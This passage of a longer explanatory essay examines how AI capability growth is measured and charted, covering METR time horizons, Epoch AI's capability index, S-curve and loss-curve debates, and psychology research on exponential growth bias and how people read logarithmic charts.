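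The logarithm of the horizon isn't a proven interval scale either. Fithian found that AI gets from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which counts against it because both are tenfold increases. The measures rank models in much the same order but give different distances between them. A chart can therefore support the claim that horizons are growing exponentially, but the claim that AI capability is growing exponentially needs an interval scale of capability, which nobody has yet.

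### An S-curve in minutes

Even the narrower claim about horizons has critics. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in November 2025. METR had said that an S-curve would put the start of the slowdown far in the future. The paper's curve put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was written.

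The disagreement comes partly from the axis. METR measures how far its curve misses each model on a logarithmic scale, while Ge and colleagues measure it in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts 1 minute for a model with a horizon of 5 minutes, and 133 minutes for a model with a horizon of 137. Both predictions are four minutes too low, but the first is wrong by a factor of five and the second by 3%. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models, while a logarithmic fit gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5. Measured in minutes, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fair, since METR never tried to minimise that error. They also tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

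Later models provide a better test of this S-curve, and it failed almost immediately. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it starts to slow down. In METR's data, as Epoch AI reproduces them, the horizon was 91 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes in early June, when it starts to slow, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 was first measured above that ceiling, although its error bar extended below it. Opus 4.6 came out four days before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, and even the bottom of its error bar, 5.3 hours, is far above the ceiling.

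Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which a language model's basic ability and its reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and the two are multiplied. In this model, growth in basic ability starts to slow in November 2024 and growth in reasoning ability in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the result for Opus 4.6 didn't refute it. METR's November 2026 update shows no sign of the flattening, but METR also changed its tasks, so the update isn't a clean test of the forecast.

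The general idea could still be right. Ge and colleagues prove that when several S-curves that start at regular intervals are multiplied together, the product keeps growing rapidly until the last curve levels off. A long exponential trend may therefore be a series of separate inventions, each of which eventually stops adding growth. How long the trend continues would then depend on whether another advance as large as reasoning comes along, and we can't predict that by fitting a curve to past horizons. Ge and colleagues consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

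### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the ECI's straight line became steeper around April 2024, with the best score rising by about 8 points a year before then and 15 points a year afterwards. However, the later rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the change could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of random resamples of the data, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a curve that steepens gradually.

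Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures by fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well.

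The fourth measure, the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, on such restricted conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

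Progress measured in ECI points seems to have sped up once, around 2024, and has since been steady at the higher rate. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The newer models' scores lie close to a straight line. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5 in June 2026, when the line was at 162.0.

But new benchmarks may have caused some of the bend. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. These benchmarks also separate models more sharply (their α values average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks), so the same gain in capability raises scores more. The ECI formula is supposed to correct for this, but the correction works only if every benchmark follows the same curve σ.

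METR's suite has a similar change of source, because its shortest tasks come from one collection and most of the longer ones from another. The trend steepens at about the point where models have completed the short ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look faster from there on. The ECI and the time horizon would then share a distortion, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML doesn't settle whether the bend is an artefact. If it is, WeirdML should show no bend, because it is a single benchmark that didn't change halfway, but Epoch AI's explanation also predicts no bend there.

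Progress in mathematics and programming probably did accelerate, because AI companies changed their training methods at about that time and aimed the new methods at those fields. It is much less clear how large the acceleration was, or whether it extended to work that a computer can't easily check. To find out, Epoch AI would need more benchmarks that work for both old and new models, and few exist.

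The trend lines drawn on a chart also affect how readers see the growth. METR has published a chart of ECI-style scores for Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased, with a recent trend of 29 points a year. On LessWrong, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it without trend lines and with different selections of models. In dprkay's view, the points also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. This reading is consistent with METR's argument against a jump alone, but it makes the change in the underlying rate much smaller.

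### When computing power is on the horizontal axis

On some AI charts, the horizontal axis is logarithmic and shows, instead of the date, the computing power used to train or run a model. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain takes many times more computing power than the last.

On an invented test, a model gains 10 points whenever its training uses ten times as much computing power. If a score of 40 costs $1 million, then at constant prices 50 costs $10 million, 60 costs $100 million and 70 costs $1 billion. The last 10 points add $900 million to the cost. On a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, the four models are evenly spaced along a rising straight line, which looks like reliable progress. On a linear cost axis, the line would rise almost vertically and then run nearly flat.

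The same series also looks steady when plotted against time. Computing power for training has grown about fivefold a year, or tenfold every 17 months, so the invented score would rise by about 7 points a year. This chart doesn't show that the steady gains depend on exponentially growing spending, which can't continue forever.

For real models, the best-known relationship of this kind concerns pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces the charts from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in computing power:

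loss = k · C^(−a)

Here C is computing power, and k and a are constants. This line is straight only if both axes are logarithmic. If a is 0.05, roughly what Kaplan and colleagues estimated, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* contrasts these poor returns with the impressive progress companies have got from scaling.

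The contrast is less puzzling once we stop assuming that equal cuts in loss produce equal gains in capability. A model that predicts text 11% better could be barely more useful, or it could be able to do a new kind of work. The horizontal axis shows the resources the improvement required, but to judge whether it was worth them, we again need a vertical axis that measures capability well.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

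In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their progress by perplexity, another form of the same measurement. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

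In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls as much in seven months as it did in the previous four years. Under the power law, we would expect the decline to slow down instead. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by the same percentage each year, and so by smaller and smaller amounts.

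This is limited evidence about AI capability in general, because the data cover 13 models from one company and the text they had to predict came from OpenAI's own code. There is also an ordinary explanation for the timing. The pseudonymous gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep section shows a backlog of improvements arriving together, and the slope should ease once the backlog has cleared. gw presents this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

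Loss also leaves out much of what makes current models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic with the company's loss curve and noted that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example from OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A chart of loss would show almost no progress between these two models, even though a gap of that size on the ECI is about a year and a half of progress at the current rate.

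In 2026 the discrepancy is reversed, with a sharp bend in the loss but none in the ECI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR suggested in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, which a loss figure doesn't capture. METR calls this a hypothesis. For now, whether AI progress accelerated in 2026 depends on whether one looks at the loss or the ECI.

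### "5,000 times more capable"

Popular accounts often skip these difficulties and describe capability itself as multiplying. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write that AI is becoming more than three times as capable each year. They project that by 2030 it will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

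The arithmetic is correct. The calculation starts from METR's time horizons at 80% success, which double about every seven months. At that pace, a 5,000-fold increase takes a little over 12 doublings, or about seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023. The problem is that the claim says "capable" instead of "able to complete tasks of a certain length".

Their two figures imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. Other measures of the same pair give very different answers:

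| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of ten kinds of mental ability | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| 50% time horizon, METR's old tasks | 8.5 minutes | 138 minutes | 16 |
| 50% time horizon, METR's new tasks | 3.6 minutes | 214 minutes | 59 |
| ECI | 126 | 150 | None, because the zero is arbitrary |

The first row comes from O'Neill and colleagues' paper, a few pages before the projection. The horizons are for one version of GPT-4, but that can't explain a spread from 2 to 59. METR's change of tasks alone more than tripled the ratio.

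O'Neill and colleagues add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but the problem with the multiplication would remain even if it did. The claim is easier to defend in the original units. If GPT-4's 80% horizon was about a minute, 5,000 times that is about 83 hours, or two working weeks. The projection is then that by 2030 AI will succeed four times out of five at self-contained software tasks that take a person two weeks. Readers can picture that, and METR or others can check it.

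## Why do people underestimate exponential growth?

People usually underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become, even when they are given plain numbers rather than a chart they could misread. Researchers call this exponential growth bias and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with questions about pollution, savings and epidemics.

### A growing index and a shrinking one

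In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers representing a pollution index and asked them to predict how it would continue. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave an estimate below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave one below a tenth of it.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give an example of an exponential series. An index stands at 3 in 1971 and at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000 in 1980. A straight line through the last two values would reach only about 613 by then.

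Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described people's answers well:

perceived growth factor = α · e^(βb)

The true growth factor is e^b, where e is about 2.718. β is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and α is a multiplier that stays the same at every growth rate. Both are 1 for someone who judges growth correctly. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With a β of 0.20 and an α of 1, a person would continue the example as if it grew by 22% a year instead of 172%, and predict about 400 for 1980. With a β of 0.04, the prediction would be about 180.

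Participants who made better estimates did so mainly by guessing larger numbers in general. They were hardly more sensitive to how fast a particular series was growing. Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that longer series didn't help either.

Timmers and Wagenaar then tried presenting growth as a quantity that shrinks. For example, population growth can be shown as less land per person, and inflation as less petrol per dollar. Their example series falls from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and should reach 3 in 1980. They gave 35 students 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each series.

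Some of the students predicted the value for 1980, and the best quarter of them got it about right. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. At the upper end of that range, a typical student would predict 10 to 13 for the falling example, which is four or five times the correct answer. By comparison, the prediction of 400 for the growing example is wrong by a factor of 55. The weakest quarter improved little, and their β was still between 0.2 and 0.3.

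The other students had to say when a series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always 1980, and even the weaker students were typically within two years of it.

The gain was smaller with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, that would reach the edge of the graph at the same moment. In 67% of the comparisons, the students expected the falling curve to get there first. A falling exponential bends most in the part people can see, while a rising one bends most in the part they have to imagine. *Forecasting exponential growth and exponential decline* (Ebersbach, Lehner and colleagues, 2008) likewise reports that earlier research found adults forecast decline more accurately than growth.

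### Loans and savings

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define the bias as a tendency to "linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". They use it to explain why savers often underestimate what an investment will be worth, and why borrowers often underestimate the interest rate on a loan when they know only its other terms. For example, someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year pays $200 in interest. The annual rate is about 35%, rather than the 20% it appears to be, because the debt shrinks with every payment.

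After accounting for many other characteristics, Stango and Zinman found that households with more exponential-growth bias borrow more, save less and prefer shorter-term financial products. These households also use more financial advice and benefit more from it. In *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) measured the bias in a representative US sample and estimated that about a third of people were fully biased. People with more of the bias had also built up fewer assets.

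People with few savings may have had less practice with compound interest, so these correlations don't prove that the bias makes people poorer. But the pattern is fairly specific. Levy and Tasoff note that Stango and Zinman's more biased households had lower net worth but no more long-term debt relative to their income, as the theory predicts.

### A worked example

In March 2020, during Switzerland's lockdown, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students about an imaginary epidemic (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). For one question, the students had to estimate by intuition, without a calculator, how many people would be infected in 30 days if a country had 974 infections and the number grew by 26% a day.

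Infections grow by 26% a day, so the correct answer for day 30 is 974 · 1.26^30, or about 999,000. The median answer was 15,000, which is 1.5% of that, and 90% of the students who got this version guessed too low. At that rate, the epidemic would pass 15,000 infections on day 12. To reach only 15,000 by day 30, it would have to grow by about 9.5% a day.

A student who started with 974 and added 26% of it (about 253) 30 times would get 8,571. The typical answer was higher than this, but far closer to it than to the correct answer.

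### Adding, anchoring or multiplying by too little

The simplest explanation is that people add where they should multiply. *Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of 7% growth over ten periods. The total gain is 97%, but many people answer closer to 70%, which is ten times seven. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (McKenzie and Liersch, 2011) found that most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

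People seem to perceive exponential growth as linear even when it has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked participants to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

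Other evidence that people add percentages instead of compounding them is ambiguous. Ensthaler and colleagues asked participants to bet on the final value of an asset that starts at 10,000 and has an equal chance of gaining 70% or losing 60% in each of 12 periods. Someone who adds the percentages expects an average gain of 5% per period and a final value of 16,000, and 43% of participants bet on the range from 12,800 to 19,200. The median result is only 989, because a 70% gain and a 60% loss together leave 68% of the money. But the mean result is about 17,960, so someone who multiplied correctly and then mistook the mean for the most likely result would have bet on the same range.

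The idea that people extend a series by adding or subtracting a constant amount also fails to explain their answers about shrinking series. The falling index drops by 694 in its last year, so anyone who subtracted that amount again would predict a value below zero for the next year. Timmers and Wagenaar's students instead predicted too slow a decline.

*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) provides more evidence that people don't simply add the same amount each time. The researchers showed 334 online participants from 43 countries three weekly counts of COVID-19 cases in a real but unnamed country, and paid a bonus for accurate predictions of the next two. In the later phase of the outbreaks, the real increase from week four to week five was typically 2.9 times the increase from week three to week four. The typical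 prediction was 1.6 times, which is more than the 1 that a straight line would have given but far less than the real figure.

Anchoring could explain errors in both directions. People may start from a number they have just seen, such as the latest value, and not move far enough from it. They would then guess too low when a series grows and too high when it shrinks. Anchoring could also explain why shrinking series are easier. The last value of the falling index, 403, is only 400 away from the correct answer, while the last value of the growing one is almost 22,000 away. Both differ from the correct answer by the same factor, so people seem to judge how far to move by differences rather than ratios.

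The starting number can't be the whole explanation, though. Schonger and Sele told some of their students that infections double every three days, which is almost the same as 26% a day. These students also started from 974, but their median answer was 256,000, 17 times higher than that of the students given the 26% rate.

Wagenaar and Timmers thought people understand that growth multiplies but use too small a factor. The Swiss answers fit this surprisingly well. Schonger and Sele also asked about growth of 9% a day, for which the correct answer is about 13,000 and the median answer was 5,000. Raising the rate from 9% to 26% multiplies the correct answer by 77, but it multiplied the median answer by only 3. Since 77 to the power of 0.25 is about 3, β is about 0.25, close to the 0.20 that Wagenaar and Sagaria found 45 years earlier for numbers.

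However, Wagenaar and Timmers attribute the mistake to misjudging how fast a series grows. The Swiss students already had the growth rate from the question, so their difficulty must have been with compounding it.

A formula that fits the answers doesn't necessarily describe how people reach them. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, call such formulas "as-if" models, which predict people's answers without claiming to describe their thinking. They compare Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula with one that Levy and Tasoff proposed:

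belief = w · x0 · (1 + r)^t + (1 − w) · x0 · (1 + r · t)

Here x0 is the starting value, r is the growth rate and t is the number of periods. The first half is the correct answer, and the second half is the answer a person gets by adding. The weight w runs from 0, for a person who only adds, to 1, for a person who gets the correct answer. To match the Swiss medians, w has to be about 0.15 at 9% growth but less than 0.01 at 26%, so no single value fits both. Stango and Zinman's version, which keeps β but fixes α at 1, has the same problem, because β has to be 0.63 at 9% growth and 0.39 at 26%.

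The most likely reason is that people use different methods. If a third of them add, some multiply by too little and a few get it right, the median estimate may not match the result of any one method. Estimates also depend on what is growing. In three experiments with 2,836 participants in total, *Exponential growth estimations and cognitive biases* found that people estimated the growth of coronavirus infections differently from that of recoveries, which poor arithmetic alone wouldn't explain.

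### What makes the errors smaller

People underestimate exponential growth considerably less when it is described in doubling times. Schonger and Sele gave one group of students daily growth rates and another the equivalent doubling times. The table shows the median answers, with the share of students who guessed too low in brackets.

| Question | Correct answer | Told the growth rate | Told the doubling time |
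|---|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days of slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | About 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Infections after 30 days of fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | About 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Infections avoided by slowing fast growth to slow growth | About 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |

For fast growth, giving students doubling times instead of growth rates cut the share who guessed too low by 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34). Their median answer was still too low by a factor of about four, which means the typical student accounted for about eight of the ten doublings. The median answer of students given growth rates was too low by a factor of 67.

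The numbers in the question may have helped people answer it. Thirty days contain exactly ten three-day doublings, which people can work through in their heads. When the doubling time was eight days, thirty days contained 3.75 doublings, and the median answer of 15,000 was slightly too high, about what four doublings would give.

Students did even better when asked about time. Schonger and Sele gave two other groups either growth rates or doubling times and asked how long it would take to reach a million infections. For fast growth, both groups' median answer was the correct 30 days. For slow growth, the correct answer is 80 days, and the medians were 90 days with growth rates and 80 with doubling times. Students also estimated how much time the country would gain by slowing the epidemic. The correct answer is about 50 days, and the medians were 60 days with growth rates and 50 with doubling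 times. Timmers and Wagenaar similarly found that students were good at estimating when a falling series would reach a given level.

The median can be correct even if most students were wrong, since many could have guessed far too high and as many far too low. With growth rates, 42% thought that reaching the million would take longer than 30 days, which is close to the half we would expect if guesses centred on the right number. Asking about time seems to remove the tendency to underestimate, but it may still leave a lot of error.

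The question about avoided infections was the hardest and the closest to a real policy decision. Students underestimated the benefit of slowing the epidemic even more than their own answers about fast and slow growth implied. When this question came first, their answers averaged about 37% of the difference between their fast-growth and slow-growth estimates if growth was described as a rate, and 14% if it was described as a doubling time. When the two simpler questions came first, these figures rose to 69% and 81%. Answering the simpler questions first made students more consistent, although their answers to those questions were often badly wrong.

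People also seem to underestimate growth less when they see plain numbers instead of a graph. Banerjee and colleagues showed the three weekly case counts to some participants as numbers and to others as a graph. They scored each prediction by how much of the coming growth it missed, measured on a logarithmic scale, so that 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 means expecting no growth. The average score was 0.48 with a graph and 0.37 with numbers, so most of the error remained even with numbers. If cases were about to rise from 1,000 to 10,000, those scores would correspond to predictions of about 3,300 and 4,300.

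Wagenaar and Sagaria also found that people underestimated growth more with graphs (β = 0.04) than with numbers (β = 0.20). Levy and Tasoff tested a simple graphical aid, and it didn't reduce the bias. This is probably because readers can see from a list of numbers that each is about three times the last, but on an ordinary graph the early values are too close together to compare.

### Education, warnings and calculators

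A university education gives little protection against underestimating exponential growth. Schonger and Sele's participants were students at Swiss universities, most often in law, medicine or architecture. The study excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering, who might have done better. Mathematical knowledge reduced the error in some experiments, but in others it made no difference until participants had some training. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of plain numbers over a graph didn't depend on education or age.

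Living through exponential growth may not help either. Participants from countries with at least 1,000 COVID-19 cases had a median error of 0.57 on Banerjee and colleagues' scale, compared with 0.35 for those from countries with fewer than 100. Banerjee and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that hope or optimism might play a part. The countries differ in many other ways, so experience may not be the cause.

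Most people already know about the bias, at least in others. After the students had made their own estimates, Schonger and Sele asked them how they thought other participants had answered the fast-growth question. Among those who knew the growth rate, 83% expected the others to guess too low, as did 91% of those who knew the doubling time. Most had guessed too low themselves, so their awareness didn't protect them, though some may have noticed the problem only when asked about the others.

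Schonger and Sele reviewed earlier experiments and report that lessons about exponential growth sometimes partly reduced the bias and sometimes had almost no effect. Correcting a specific mistake may be more useful than a general warning. Lammers and colleagues found that correcting people's picture of coronavirus growth increased their support for social distancing. The bias seems less closely linked to what people do. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, people's errors on a prediction task explained less than 1% of the differences in how carefully they said they followed safety advice.

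Schonger and Sele suggest that people could use the rule of 72 to convert growth rates into doubling times themselves. Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, which is 2.8 days for growth of 26% a day and 8 days for 9%. Their experiment gave students the doubling times, so it didn't test whether people would remember and use the rule.

A calculator can fix only some of the errors people make about exponential growth. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, separate arithmetic problems, which it can fix, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding how growth compounds. The amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic was only weakly related to how much it would help them. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people overestimated their ability to answer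 questions about exponential growth, and their ability to do so with a spreadsheet. Levy and Tasoff think this overconfidence explains why there is so little demand for tools that would correct the mistake.

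## Do readers understand logarithmic charts?

A logarithmic axis turns an exponential curve into a straight line, which people can extend fairly well, so it looks like an obvious remedy for exponential growth bias. In spring 2020, newspapers and governments published COVID-19 charts on both linear and logarithmic scales, and several research groups tested how the public read them.

Studies of logarithmic charts reach different conclusions, mostly because the researchers asked people to do different things with the charts. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) urged the media to use linear charts by default. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) recommended logarithmic charts for the early phase of an epidemic. Sevi and colleagues found that the scale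 made no difference to what Canadians thought of their lockdown.

### Reading values and comparing increases

In April 2020, Romano and colleagues recruited 2,074 US residents online and showed them a chart of total US deaths from COVID-19. About half saw the chart with a linear axis and the rest saw it with a logarithmic one. The researchers asked whether deaths had risen more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. They report in a blog post, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, but only 41% of the logarithmic group did.

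Guessing between the two weeks would give the right answer 50% of the time, so the logarithmic chart seems to have misled people. The later week added more deaths, but the growth rate was falling, so the logarithmic line had begun to flatten. Anyone who took a gentler slope to mean fewer deaths would pick the wrong week. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

Participants might have known the answer from the news, so Romano and colleagues also asked a similar question about an invented disease. Their regression results imply that 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered it correctly.

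*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at where readers go wrong. The researchers gave 95 students in Vilnius a chart of invented daily case numbers for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. On one question, the correct answer was 300 cases, which lies about halfway between the labels for 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis. With the linear chart, 86% of students chose this answer from four options, compared with 42% with the logarithmic chart, where many of the others chose 500.

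Students made the same mistake when they compared increases. In the linear group, 95% correctly identified whether Spain's cases had risen more between days 4 and 5 or between days 6 and 7, compared with 42% in the logarithmic group. Another 52% of the logarithmic group thought the two increases were the same, because the line climbed equally far in both periods. When asked how the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic had changed, 93% of the linear group and 54% of the logarithmic group answered correctly.

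Mathematical training didn't prevent these errors. Half the students studied computer science and half studied foreign languages. The two groups did about equally well, although the computer science students were more confident. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which professional ecologists read linear charts more accurately than logarithmic ones.

Better labels might have helped readers. A commenter on Romano and colleagues' post pointed out that their linear axis had a label every 10,000 deaths, while the logarithmic axis had none between 10,000 and 100,000. Romano and colleagues replied that they had taken the chart from a popular website to make the test realistic, and accepted that a different logarithmic chart might do better. Their result is therefore good evidence about the logarithmic charts people saw in 2020, but weaker evidence about the best ones a designer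 could make.

### Judging how fast something grows

Growth rates should be easier to judge on a logarithmic chart than on a linear one, since the slope of the line shows the rate directly. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked participants whether cases in the Czech Republic were more likely to grow as they had in Spain, which had a large and early outbreak, or as in Finland, which had a small one. In the logarithmic group, 96% correctly chose Spain, compared with only 60% of the linear group, which is little better than guessing. The Czech outbreak was still at an early stage, so on the linear chart it looked more like Finland's.

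In *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) tested whether people can see differences between growth curves. They showed 311 participants sets of 20 small charts without numbers and asked them to find the one chart in each set that showed a different type of exponential curve. All the curves covered the same range of values, so participants had to judge by shape. Participants found the odd chart in 65% of trials on the logarithmic scale and 47% on the linear scale. Guessing would give 5% on either scale.

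The advantage depended on the curves. People did equally well on both scales when the odd chart was much more strongly curved than the others, but did better on the linear scale when it was moderately curved and the others were nearly straight. People find it easier to spot a curve among straight lines than a straight line among curves, and changing the scale changes which charts look straight. Depending on the combination of curves, accuracy ranged from 3% to 92% on the linear scale and from 47% to 89% on the logarithmic scale.

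However, readers can see that two slopes differ without knowing what the difference means. Ryan and Evers, in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, asked online participants to rank three countries by how soon their COVID-19 cases would double. On a logarithmic chart, participants should have needed only to compare slopes. Yet among the 384 people analysed, those with logarithmic charts ranked the countries no more accurately than those with linear ones. Many may not have known that a steeper slope means a shorter doubling time. In another of Ryan and Evers's studies, only 43% of participants could identify the main feature of a logarithmic chart, even after an explanation.

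### Predicting future values

The results for prediction are the hardest to reconcile. Romano and colleagues asked participants to predict the total number of American deaths a week later. The total was 39,014 when the experiment began and 54,256 on the target date. The linear group predicted 63,429 on average and the logarithmic group 71,250. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group made predictions within the 95% range of a statistical forecast, which the researchers counted as accurate.

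Both averages were too high, which is the opposite of exponential growth bias. The logarithmic group's larger error may have come partly from misreading the axis. On a logarithmic axis, 54,256 lies 73% of the way from 10,000 to 100,000. Someone who imagined the line reaching exactly the right point but read the axis as linear would have answered about 76,000. Romano and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the higher number at the top of the logarithmic axis acted as an anchor.

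Ryan and Evers also concluded that logarithmic charts make predictions worse, but their evidence is fairly weak. They showed 266 people real case counts for four countries and asked for predictions up to ten days ahead. Logarithmic charts increased the average error by about 14,000 cases in the analysis they emphasise, but the scale made no significant difference in the analysis they had committed to in advance. They argue, plausibly, that the planned analysis was unsuitable because it included extreme answers, but they chose the other analysis after they had the data.

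The same thing happened when they gave 403 people data from an invented outbreak. The planned analysis found no significant difference, while the later one found an increase in error of about 900 cases. Numeracy seems to have mattered more than the scale, since each additional correct answer on a ten-question test was associated with an error about 1,600 cases smaller.

In another study by Ryan and Evers, 76% of predictions from linear charts were too low, compared with 61% from logarithmic charts. Yet the average error was larger with logarithmic charts for most countries. This can happen when people's answers are more scattered, especially if the error is measured in cases. If the true number is 10,000, predicting twice as many gives an error of 10,000, while predicting half as many gives an error of only 5,000. A scale that leads more people to guess too high can therefore reduce the bias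 toward low predictions and still increase the average error.

Hutzler and colleagues found a clearer advantage for logarithmic charts. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Each person saw five epidemics on both scales, with an axis that ended at either 1,000 or 10,000. Cases grew by an average of 31% to 38% a day, though growth slowed over time.

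For the slowest epidemic, predictions from logarithmic charts were close to correct, while those from linear charts were too low. Predictions from logarithmic charts were also better for the second slowest. For the three fastest epidemics, people generally guessed too low on both scales, and predictions were worse mainly on the linear chart with the longer axis. On that chart, all 20 days of data lay in the bottom tenth, so the growth was hard to see. Axis length made no difference with logarithmic charts.

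Hutzler and colleagues' task differed from Romano and colleagues' in two important ways. Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic scales to everyone at the start and pointed out which scale each chart used, while Romano and colleagues gave only a short explanation like those in newspapers. Hutzler and colleagues also asked about much more growth. Even their slowest epidemic grew more than sevenfold in the final ten days, which is nearly three doublings, while US deaths rose by 39% in Romano and colleagues' target week, about half a doubling. A reader who extends the curve on a linear chart as if it were straight will be nearly right over half a doubling but far too low over nearly three.

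Readers may continue a line on a logarithmic chart correctly and still get the wrong number from it. In one experiment in Robinson's 2022 dissertation, *Human Perception of Exponentially Increasing Data Displayed on a Log Scale*, people drew the continuation of a trend. For fast growth, their forecasts were clearly too low on the linear scale and better on the logarithmic one. But in a separate experiment on chart comprehension, people estimated large values less accurately on the logarithmic scale, partly because they rounded their answers or stayed too close to a familiar number.

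The students in Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' study fit this explanation. Those who saw the logarithmic chart were far more likely than those who saw the linear one to recognise that Czech cases would follow the Spanish pattern, but they overestimated the figure for day 10. The linear group underestimated it, with average answers of 282 among language students and 414 among computer scientists, compared with the correct answer of 640.

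### Worry and policy preferences

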